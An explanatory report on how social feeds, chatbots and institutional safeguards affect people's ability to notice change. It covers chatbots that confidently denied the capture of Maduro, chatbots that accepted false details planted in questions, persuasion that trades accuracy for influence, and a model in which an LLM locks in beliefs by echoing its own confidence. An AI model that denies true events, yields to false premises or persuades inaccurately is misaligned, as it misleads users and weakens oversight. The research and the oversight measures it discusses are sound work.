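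Switching between X's chronological and algorithmic feeds, in either direction, did not affect affective polarisation or party loyalty. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, opinions on current issues may change more easily than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings in one week, but they did so by targeting the most hostile posts. X's algorithm changed the mix of political content much less. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one.

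These effects depend on the platform and its owner. They seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to confirm this. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally might not have shifted average opinion.

### Whether feeds bring news sooner

Few of these experiments measured what participants knew about recent events. A dash in the table marks an outcome the experiment did not measure.

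| Change to the feed | Affective polarisation | Variety | Knowledge of recent news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order, Facebook and Instagram | No detectable effect | On Facebook, less from both like-minded and opposing sources | No detectable effect |
| No reshared posts, Facebook | No detectable effect | More from moderate sources | Lower among participants |
| No access for six weeks, Facebook | No significant effect | — | Slightly lower |
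| Hostile posts moved up or down, X | Changed by about 2 points | — | — |
| Algorithm switched on or off, X | No detectable effect | Algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news outlets and more from activists | — |

The experiments that lowered people's knowledge removed something from Facebook rather than reordering posts. When researchers removed reshared posts, the proportion of political news in people's feeds fell by more than half, according to Scimex, and participants knew less about the news. The effect was no longer statistically clear when the researchers weighted the sample to represent Facebook users in general.

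In the other experiment, researchers paid Facebook users $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks before the election. A comparison group got $25 to stay off for one week. Participants then had to tell real recent events from plausible ones that had not happened. The six-week group scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average person to roughly the 46th percentile. They may have become slightly better at recognising misinformation, but that result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested.

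So Facebook seems to help people keep up with the news a little, but this doesn't show how quickly they hear it. On a survey about events from recent weeks, someone who heard within minutes gets the same score as someone who heard two days later.

The evidence on speed comes mostly from individual events. On 1 May 2011, Keith Urbahn, a former Pentagon official, wrote on Twitter that he had heard the United States had killed Osama bin Laden. Television networks reported it about 20 minutes later, and President Obama announced it more than an hour after Urbahn's post. Posts can also contain early signs that no editor has collected, such as the Weibo complaints that helped predict protests in China.

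People remember the early posts that turned out to be true, but others are false. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House, and American share prices briefly fell by about 1%. More systematic evidence also suggests that Twitter's advantage over news agencies is smaller than the memorable cases imply. In a 2013 study, Saša Petrović and colleagues compared 77 days of Twitter posts with news agency reports and found that neither was consistently first with major events. Twitter's advantage was that it covered many minor events that the agencies ignored.

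These early leads came from the huge number of people who could post, some of whom were close to the event and none of whom had to wait for an editor. Ranking played no part, because Twitter didn't introduce its ranking algorithm until 2016. An algorithm can then spread such a post further. If many people reply to the report about the factory within minutes, the algorithm predicts that everyone is more likely to reply to it, including people who don't follow its author. In a chronological feed, those people would see it only if someone they follow reposted it.

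Ranking can also delay when users see new stories. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the median post in X's algorithmic feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. A post usually needs time to collect that many likes, so the algorithm may favour stories that have already spread widely, though the researchers did not report how old the posts were. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one. Users may still have heard the same news from activists, but nobody tested this.

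Feeds probably pick up a change fastest when it is sudden and dramatic, because people react to it at once. A gradual regime change may never produce a post that many people want to answer. Missed mortgage payments in America rose by small amounts each month in 2006, and a post about any one of those increases would have ranked below a familiar argument. Newspaper editors also overlook slow changes, but they can keep a reporter on a dull subject for months before readers show any interest in it.

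## Can chatbots lock in outdated or false beliefs?

Chatbots can miss even sudden, dramatic news that feeds spread quickly. On 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, Brian Barrett of Wired asked several chatbots about it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), ChatGPT's answer began "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, which advertises real-time web search, also denied the capture, adding that such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

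### Why the denial was so confident

The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024, and text from before that date described Maduro as in power. Chatbots can get around the cutoff by searching the web and adding recent pages to the model's input. But searching is expensive and slow, so companies use automatic routing to decide which questions need it. The routing can skip a search that was needed if the question looks like one that old text can answer.

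CJR blames how chatbots route questions more than it blames their old data. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to use less computing power on the answer. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts more of the blame on LLMs themselves, because their knowledge remains fixed at the time of their training.

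Marcus also found that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem within hours. If so, the correct answer on 5 January is weaker evidence of how well the routing works for other news. In any case, the error needed both causes. A chatbot with old data can still answer correctly if it searches, or if nothing has changed since the data was collected.

But a chatbot with old data could simply have answered that it had no information. A short calculation suggests why it might deny the event instead. Suppose that 20% of dramatic claims like this one are true, and that a true one leaves a trace in the training text 99% of the time. If there is no trace, the chance that the claim is true falls to

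0.2 × 0.01 / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8) = 0.25%

That reasoning works for an event in 2020. If the event happened after the cutoff, the text would contain no trace of it even if the claim were true, so the chance should stay at 20%. An LLM doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it has learned from many articles debunking rumours, and its answers can follow the same pattern even when the rumour is true.

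### Later tests on fresh news

Chatbots usually do much better than this. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them for two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on the same day's BBC News reports in six languages. Four chatbots answered over 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash with 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. Without search, accuracy was only 51% to 61%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. Accuracy also fell by 16 to 17 percentage points when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

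Few of the errors resembled the Maduro case. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 71.5% came from searches that found nothing useful or found a source with different details. In 123 cases the chatbot relied on its own reasoning or earlier beliefs over what it had found, and in 27 it confused time periods or gave outdated information. These 150 answers make up 1.2% of all 12,600. However, the questions mostly asked for details such as a figure or a place, for which old text would seldom suggest a definite answer. Questions are a harder test when the correct answer contradicts something long established in the model's training data.

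The chatbots did worst in Hindi, answering 79% correctly, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When they failed to find the Hindi report, they often relied on an English source on the same subject. For example, when asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, a chatbot answered 10%. The BBC's Hindi report gave 7%, but English sources gave 10% to 12%. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions. A local report can therefore have no effect on the answer most people get, even when local readers can easily find it.

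Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) also added small false details to some questions about American and Canadian news. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on the normal questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. The worst of them accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro detected the most false details, 80%, but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

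These chatbots accepted something false, whereas ChatGPT denied something true in January. Training a chatbot to challenge users more often will probably make it accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones. The February test measured only how chatbots handle false details. A matching test would measure how they handle true events that contradict what they learned before their training cutoff.

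Tests with harder questions have given worse results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots about claims just before it published its own checks, and some chatbots wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel. Fact-checkers choose claims that people are likely to get wrong, so Full Fact's results don't show how often chatbots mislead users overall.

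### How a loop could lock in a belief

Lock-in occurs only if a chatbot's error feeds back into the evidence, so a wrong answer that disappears within two days does not qualify. When a chatbot accepts a user's mistake and repeats it in fluent prose, the user may take the answer as independent confirmation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if this continues across a whole population using an LLM that learns from its users.

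In their model, everyone estimates the same number. Each person takes a new reading of it every round, with random errors that are independent of other people's. Confidence is one divided by the variance of the estimate, so a person who has taken 20 readings is twice as confident as one who has taken ten. When people combine two independent estimates, the confidences add up, and the more confident estimate gets more weight.

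The model has one LLM and N − 1 users. The LLM multiplies each user's stated confidence by a fraction λ₁, and each user multiplies the LLM's by a fraction λ₂. Qiu and colleagues call these fractions trust.

1. The LLM gives all its users an estimate with confidence C.
2. Each user adds λ₂ × C to the confidence from their own readings.
3. The LLM learns from all N − 1 users and adds up λ₁ times the confidence of each.
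4. Part of that total is new evidence, but (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × C of it is the LLM's own confidence coming back.

The multiplier is k = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. If k is below 1, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the total stays limited. If k is above 1, the repetitions grow without limit and eventually outweigh all new evidence. With 100 users, trust of 0.1 in each direction makes k exactly 1, so any higher trust leads to lock-in.

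The table shows how heavily the LLM's estimate counts a user's first reading, compared with a reading it has only just received.

| k | After 10 round trips | After 50 round trips | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 7 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1.1 | 19 times | 1,281 times | none |

Qiu and colleagues checked the threshold by running 15 numerical simulations at each of three values of k. At 0.9, the shared estimates approached the truth. At 1.0, they still moved towards it but became overconfident, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

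The theorem appears to contain a misprint. As printed, it applies to each user's private belief, which is the average of that user's own readings. But that average must approach the truth as readings accumulate, whatever the LLM does. The proof in the appendix defines the error using the combined belief, which includes what the user learned from the LLM, so the theorem is almost certainly meant to apply to that belief. In the model, then, every user still has private evidence that could correct the shared belief, but gives it almost no weight.

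A shared estimate that counts as "wrong" may be only slightly off. With 100 users and k at 1.1, the early readings dominate, but they're equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones, so the estimate would typically miss the truth by about 2% of one reading's typical error. It would be badly wrong mainly if users shared a bias from the start or if the truth changed later.

Qiu and colleagues assume that the truth never changes, but the same arithmetic applies when it does. Suppose the true value changes after 50 round trips, and another 50 follow. Without the loop, people who average all their readings equally would move halfway to the new value. With k at 0.9, the LLM's estimate would move 45% of the way. With k at 1.1, it would move 0.8% of the way and would never get past 1%. So a loop slightly above the threshold can permanently hide a regime change, while one below it does little extra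 harm.

### Whether the assumptions hold

The result depends above all on the assumption that neither users nor the LLM discount repeated information. A reader who sees the same agency report in five newspapers should count it once, and a user who knows that an LLM learned from people like her should similarly discount its answers. In the model, she treats its answer as new evidence, and the LLM treats her reply the same way. Qiu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that developers train on users' preferences as if earlier models hadn't influenced those preferences, and that people often see LLMs as neutral third parties. If either side discounted enough of the repetition, k would fall below 1.

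The threshold is also probably harder to reach than it looks. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to Suzgun and colleagues, so k would be 8 million if trust were fixed at 0.1 in each direction. But an LLM that learns from more people will normally give each of them less weight. If it averages their beliefs instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ is 1 / (N − 1) and k equals λ₂. Lock-in would then require users to trust the LLM more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that trust tends to shrink as a group grows.

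The loop may also be slow. Each round trip in the model requires users to absorb the LLM's answers and a developer to train on what they then write. If that happened twice a year, 50 round trips would take 25 years. In that time, the LLM can search the web, developers can train it on problems whose answers software can check, and journalists can publish corrections, none of which the model includes. One search changed ChatGPT's answer about Maduro because the evidence was public and unambiguous. A belief that no single report can confirm or refute, such as that a country's economy is still sound, could be much harder to change.

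Faster retraining would help an LLM keep up with events, but it could strengthen the feedback loop. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model an AI system that combines people's beliefs, and find a threshold for how fast it updates. Only below that speed does some range of training weights reliably improve what people learn across a broad class of environments. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every environment, and replacing them with one global system worsened learning about at least one topic.

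### The simulated debate

Qiu and colleagues also tested the loop with beliefs expressed in words. They used GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people and an "authority" that saw the group's opinions and advised each person. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum. One was whether population decline is good for future generations, and another was whether Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring. Across eight runs of up to 200 rounds, opinions on every topic ended up bunched near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at around 0.1 or 0.9.

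The instructions probably caused some of the bunching. They described the authority as an expert and told it to choose one of the existing opinions. They also required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and barred them from answering that the issue was complex, which pushes answers towards the ends of the scale. Nobody received new evidence after the start. The topics were matters of opinion, so the simulation shows how variety can disappear but can't show a group settling on something false.

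### What real users wrote

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the messages and arranged them in a tree that runs from general subjects to specific ones. They measured variety by how far apart in the tree two concepts picked at random from users' messages usually were. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

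The variety of concepts on moral and political subjects fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The variety of all concepts fell in both groups. People may have moved some kinds of task from one model to the other, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference on moral and political subjects.

The researchers then looked for a sudden bend in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, variety began to fall faster, or to rise more slowly, after all three switches they could test. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern for two of the switches but gave mixed results for the third.

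A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences such as language and conversation length. In all six variants of this analysis, new model versions were associated with less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07). Because the six variants used overlapping data, their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

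Even a clear bend wouldn't prove that the loop caused it. A new version can also have a different style or refuse different requests, which may change what people ask. OpenAI listed the same training cutoff, September 2021, for every GPT-3.5 version in the data. That was before ChatGPT existed, so users' beliefs could have influenced those versions only through later adjustments. It is also unclear from the messages whether anyone's beliefs changed, since a user who stops asking about religion may have found a better source or lost interest. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could run most easily.

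### Less searching, less to learn from

In the lock-in model, people keep taking readings even when they ignore them. In two other models, AI can lead people to gather less evidence. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) starts from LLMs' tendency to give common answers and leave out rare ones. In his model, people choose between cheap AI-assisted learning, which misses the rare information, and a more expensive method that covers everything. In his main example, making the AI method 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

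This matters for regime changes because only a few people may notice the early signs, as with American housing in 2006. In Peterson's model, the effect is limited because people can pay for the fuller method when they realise that rare information is valuable, though they are least likely to realise this after a long quiet period.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on what people contribute to others when they learn for themselves. Good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. In an example from the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor needs to know how shares differ from government bonds and how much risk she can afford. While working this out, she adds a little to what everyone knows, perhaps by asking a question where others can read it. An AI system that gives her good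 personal advice saves her the effort, but nobody else learns from the advice.

A simple example shows when this leads to collapse. Suppose a tenth of a community's knowledge goes out of date each year and its members' learning exactly replaces it, until AI advice halves their learning. If they keep adding that smaller amount every year, the stock of knowledge settles at half its old size. But if they learn less as the stock shrinks, adding only 5% of what is left each year, the stock shrinks by 5% a year towards zero. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the two kinds of knowledge are worth more together, so people have less reason to learn about their own situation as general knowledge declines. A regime change would speed up the decline because more of the old knowledge would go out of date at once.

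In their model, better AI helps people up to a point and then leaves them worse off, if people readily cut back on learning when they get good advice. Nobody has measured how readily people cut back, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls the model's pivotal number. The paper also disputes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge itself. If an AI system could test new ideas and publish what it found, people's own learning would matter less.

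The same critique cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. This fits the first step of the argument, since a programmer who gets her answer from a chatbot leaves nothing for others to read. But it doesn't show that programmers as a group know less. Some of the missing questions were probably repeats of old ones. Others may have been the first reports of faults in new software, and the loss would be much more serious if it were mainly of these.

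### Experiments with people

The models assume that chatbots change people's beliefs, and experiments on people can test this. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) proposes three conditions for saying that someone has handed over a belief to an AI system: the AI's answer must have helped to cause the belief, the person must reason or act on it, and the belief must last. Most experiments test the first two conditions, but lock-in depends mainly on whether the belief lasts.

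The closest laboratory version of the loop is an experiment by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. People looked at groups of faces and judged whether they were on average more happy or more sad. They leaned slightly towards sad, choosing it about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their judgments exaggerated this bias and chose sad about 65% of the time. When new participants saw the algorithm's judgments, they also began choosing sad more often, and the effect was stronger than when people learned from other people. The experiment shows how a bias can grow in one pass through the loop, but it didn't test whether the bias would keep growing over many.

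In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested whether people defer to an AI system's predictions about their own behaviour. In their main experiments, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first box always held $1. The second held $3 if an AI system had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

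Between 41% and 45% of participants took only the second box, compared with 15% to 26% when a random draw had filled it. The prediction was not real, and participants had no information about the AI's accuracy. In a separate test with everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI, so people may be deferring to any apparent expert.

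Another 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. The share who took only the second box fell over the rounds but was still 31% in the last one. Across both halves of the experiment, the AI's predictions never changed, but its accuracy rose from 51% to 59% because people adjusted their behaviour to fit the predictions, like the borrowers and viewers whose behaviour partly follows a forecast.

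Naito and Shirado conclude that the effect persists after repeated failures. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because participants who took both boxes saw the AI succeed, and the comparison group for the last round had made only one choice. The steady fall suggests that many people do learn from feedback. The experiment also concerned predictions about the participants themselves, and people may respond differently to a claim about the world that they can check elsewhere.

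Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk to GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed, and instructed the model to argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average. The effect was still there two months later, so the change can meet Guingrich and colleagues' condition that it lasts. But most of those theories were old, and the model's training text contained plenty of evidence against them.

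That ability becomes dangerous when the training text is out of date. Suzgun and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and in which methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. Like a good debunking, the Maduro denials appealed to official records and explained how the supposedly false story might have spread. A user who doubted them could learn from any news site within a minute that they were wrong. An official asking whether an ally's government is still stable, or a fund manager asking whether a bank is still safe, may have no such source to check.

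## Which safeguards keep institutions able to notice change?

To help it notice change, an institution can collect some evidence that its AI system doesn't influence. This takes money and staff time every year, including the many years in which nothing important changes.

### Drift monitoring and random audits

Banks already check their credit models for drift, meaning a difference between the cases a model now scores and those it was trained on. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each band of credit scores today with the share when the bank built the model. For each band, the bank multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results.

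| Score band | Share when the bank built the model | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Middle | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |

The total here is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a bank can ignore a total below 0.1 and should treat one above 0.25 as a major change, so it should look more closely in this case. The bank can run this check quickly and easily because it doesn't have to wait for any loans to come due. But the check only detects a change in who applies, so it could miss that the same people have become more likely to repay because of a new employer.

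To detect that kind of change, an institution needs outcomes from cases its system didn't choose, such as loans approved at random. One of the longest-running examples in government is the American food assistance program, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. Reviewers check each household's circumstances and recalculate what it should have received, and federal staff recheck some of the reviews. States also sample cases in which they refused or ended benefits, so they can find mistaken refusals even if nobody appeals.

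In the 2024 fiscal year, overpayments and underpayments totaled 10.9% of benefits, up from 7.4% in 2019. A state that replaced its caseworkers' judgment with an AI system could use the same sample to see whether mistakes became more common. Similarly, collecting payslips for 100 randomly chosen Robodebt cases would have shown within weeks that averaging produced false debts.

Random audits can give misleading results if the auditors have a stake in the outcome. States faced financial penalties for high SNAP error rates and could earn bonuses for low ones. In 2015 the Department of Agriculture's inspector general reported that states had used consultants and review committees to keep errors out of the figures. The department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016, and in 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle claims that they had submitted misleading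 data. The national error rate rose from 3.7% in 2014 to 6.3% in 2017. Some of that rise may have been real, but much of it probably reflects more honest counting.

Audits are also weak at detecting changes that affect few people. With 1,000 sampled cases and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points. If a change affects one household in 100, the sample will contain about ten affected households, too few to move the error rate beyond that margin. An agency can sample more heavily from small groups, but it has to decide in advance which groups to watch. Surveys and complaints can help it choose, provided the AI system doesn't decide which of these staff read.

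### Different models

Institutions could also avoid making the same mistake at the same time by using different models. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, from October 2026, tests this for AI systems that manage ordinary investors' savings. In its main simulation, AI agents manage 5% of the value of a market of 20 large American shares. The same provider supplies 80.5% of the agents, a figure based on chatbot usage in September 2026.

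Each simulated agent predicts which shares will do well and adjusts its client's holdings. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half of the agents have a volatility target, so they hold less in shares when prices swing more. If the target is 10% and volatility rises to 20%, the agent halves its shareholdings. Three agents in ten halve their shareholdings once the client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.

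The simulation measures how far the agents' own trading pushes down the whole market over five days, in the worst 1% of cases. The table shows how several remedies changed this figure, and the last column shows their effect on clients' annual returns after allowing for risk and trading costs.

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide falls | Effect on clients, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
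| Ten equally popular providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| Much more personalised views | +6% | +0.41 |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Different triggers for automatic selling | −52% | −0.02 |
| A cap on the agents' trading when it is unusually heavy | −35% | 0.00 |
| The last three together | −63% | +0.36 |

Varying the models did not reduce market-wide falls because an agent's views mostly affect which shares it prefers. An agent that becomes keener on one company buys its shares and sells another's. The whole market falls when agents reduce all their holdings together, which the risk checks made them do in the simulation. It is uncertain whether the combined remedy benefits clients, since further tests with different assumptions gave results ranging from a loss to a gain. It consistently reduced market-wide falls, by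 59% to 70% across all 14 variations.

The best remedy depended on the type of rule. When every agent had a volatility target, giving them different triggers reduced the worst falls by 65%. When every agent instead sold after a loss, different triggers had no clear effect, but spreading trades over five days reduced the worst falls by 34%.

Using different models protects much better against a fault in one model than against false information that every model receives. False news that reached only one provider's agents pushed the market down by 1.05% when that provider was dominant, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false news reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% in both cases.

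These results come from agents that follow fixed rules, and a language model might react differently. The simulation also leaves out investors who would buy when the agents sold too much. More importantly, it takes the shares' underlying values from historical data and counts any further price movement the agents cause as a distortion, so the agents can never discover bad news before it appears in the price. In a real market, slower selling would also delay some justified falls. The simulation is fair evidence that limits on automatic selling can prevent a panic, but it doesn't show that they help investors recognise a regime change.

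There is also a theoretical argument that agents can move together even if they all use different models. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, consider agents that respond to one another. Each agent's losses are the cost of its own mistakes plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average losses. Solving for the average across a large group gives

average loss = average cost of own mistakes / (1 − λ)

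Suppose each agent's own mistakes cause an average loss of 1. If agents defer little to each other in calm markets and λ is 0.2, the average loss across the group is 1.25. If they defer more in a crisis and λ rises to 0.6, the average loss doubles to 2.5, even though the agents share no model and their own mistakes are independent.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest designing agents that don't become more deferential under stress, or dividing them into groups that don't interact. If two groups each have a 10% chance of a crisis, independently of each other, the chance that both have one at once is only 1%. But they acknowledge that a general panic would reach every group. They also call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has tested it. Hansen and Lee's herding experiments suggest only that λ depends on how firms instruct their agents.

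A single bank or agency can still benefit from a second model built from different data. Suppose the two models normally agree on 95% of cases, and agreement falls to 85% over a month. Something has probably changed, and staff can examine the cases where the models disagree before any outcomes arrive. The institution must pay for and maintain a second system that may be less accurate than the first. If the two models have similar training data, they may also keep agreeing while both become wrong.

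### Do human reviewers catch errors?

A human reviewer can notice things that a model's inputs leave out, such as the factory closure missing from a loan form. But reviewers tend to trust automated advice too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the system didn't flag. Omissions are especially dangerous after a regime change, because the system is unlikely to flag a kind of problem that was absent from its data.

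*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants corrected fewer mistakes when corrections took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer, and attitudes to AI predicted success better than demographics did. Mistakes that reviewers accept can enter the training data for later models. Human review then becomes part of the feedback loop and may make the data look more reliable than they are.

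Experts have the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. So people don't always defer to a system for long. But a return to old habits doesn't show that the judges noticed something new, and their habits may be as outdated as a model.

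Much of the research uses artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. Participants in an experiment have no backlog of cases, and nobody's benefits depend on their answers. Michigan's unemployment agency provides some evidence from real decisions. Between 2013 and 2015, it used software called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. The agency later reviewed its findings of fraud and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong. Staff had some involvement in another 22,589, and 44% of those were still wrong, which is roughly 10,000 false accusations. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure how many errors they prevented.

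Reviews can reduce people's reliance on AI by having them decide before they see its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An explanation from the system can make them rely on it more, unless it makes the answer much easier to check. References to the source text do this better than a paragraph of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly influence how they use it later, which is another reason reviewers may keep trusting a reliable system after conditions change.

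An institution can measure its reviewers' vigilance by planting mistakes in the material they check. Airports do this with X-ray machines that occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Suppose an agency mixes 20 false summaries in with its real ones, and reviewers catch 12 of them, or 60%. They also find 30 real mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, reviewers caught about 60% of those too, so there were about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real mistakes, and about 20 got through.

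The test takes up reviewers' time, and the agency must remove every planted mistake before it affects anyone. The test also works best for known kinds of mistake. Nobody can plant a mistake typical of a new regime before the regime changes, so a reviewer may score well on the test and still miss the mistakes that matter most.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, the developer must supply the system in a way that lets its overseers understand its limits and detect anomalies. The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, override an output and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, according to the text reproduced by activemind.legal.

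Article 14 of the AI Act requires systems to make human oversight possible, which is easier to check than whether anyone carries it out. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts the duty concerning awareness on developers and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a bank could train its loan officers about automation bias but still give them too many files to review carefully. The paper also considers the duty hard to enforce. Article 26 adds a requirement that organisations using these systems choose overseers with the necessary competence and authority, and Article 72 requires developers to monitor performance for as long as the system is in use. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of biased outputs affecting future inputs, which it calls a feedback loop.

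These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them to the following dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment, employment and law enforcement
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet European safety rules, such as medical devices

The delay came partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, had been published by then and the rest were still in development. The new dates are fixed whether or not the standards are ready, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

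A system in service before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. This could give companies a reason to keep an old model running when they ought to replace it. The effect is likely to be smaller in government, because the original Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changed.

An organisation probably can't avoid the rules by having someone sign each decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) says the European Commission's draft guidance on employment takes into account how much a system influences the decision, even if a human formally makes it. European data protection law already takes a similar approach. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit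 score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

### Halts, expiry dates and manual fallbacks

When an AI system may be acting on outdated information, stopping it limits the damage while people find out what has changed. Similarly, American stock exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% in a day, and again if it falls by 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020.

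A halt doesn't show whether a fall is justified, and investors who expect one can make the fall worse by selling early. In January 2016 China introduced rules that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close that investors had reason to sell before they were locked in. The rules closed the market early on two of their first four trading days, and regulators suspended them the same week. We can't know how far prices would have fallen without the rules, but their quick withdrawal shows that badly chosen thresholds can undermine a halt.

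Slowing withdrawals can also help. In simulated bank runs by Fu and colleagues, the bank failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form groups whose members had to give notice before withdrawing. Groups worked best when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had weakened the bank. However, those banks were all viable if depositors stayed. At an insolvent bank, the same notice requirement would trap depositors and delay a useful warning.

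Halts respond to a visible emergency, whereas an outdated model can do slow damage that never triggers one. An expiry date deals with this by withdrawing permission to use the model unless someone shows that it still works. Suppose a thorough review costs $50,000, an outdated model costs the institution $1 million a year, and a regime change happens on average once every five years. If reviews are T years apart, a change goes unnoticed for about T / 2 years on average. The expected cost per year is then roughly

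50,000 / T + 0.2 × 1,000,000 × T / 2

This is lowest when T is about 0.7, or eight and a half months. If a review cost four times as much, the best interval would double. The calculation optimistically assumes that every review detects the change. Officials can also come to treat renewal as a formality. Congress repeatedly extended three surveillance powers that were due to expire under the 2001 Patriot Act or a later law, before they lapsed in 2020.

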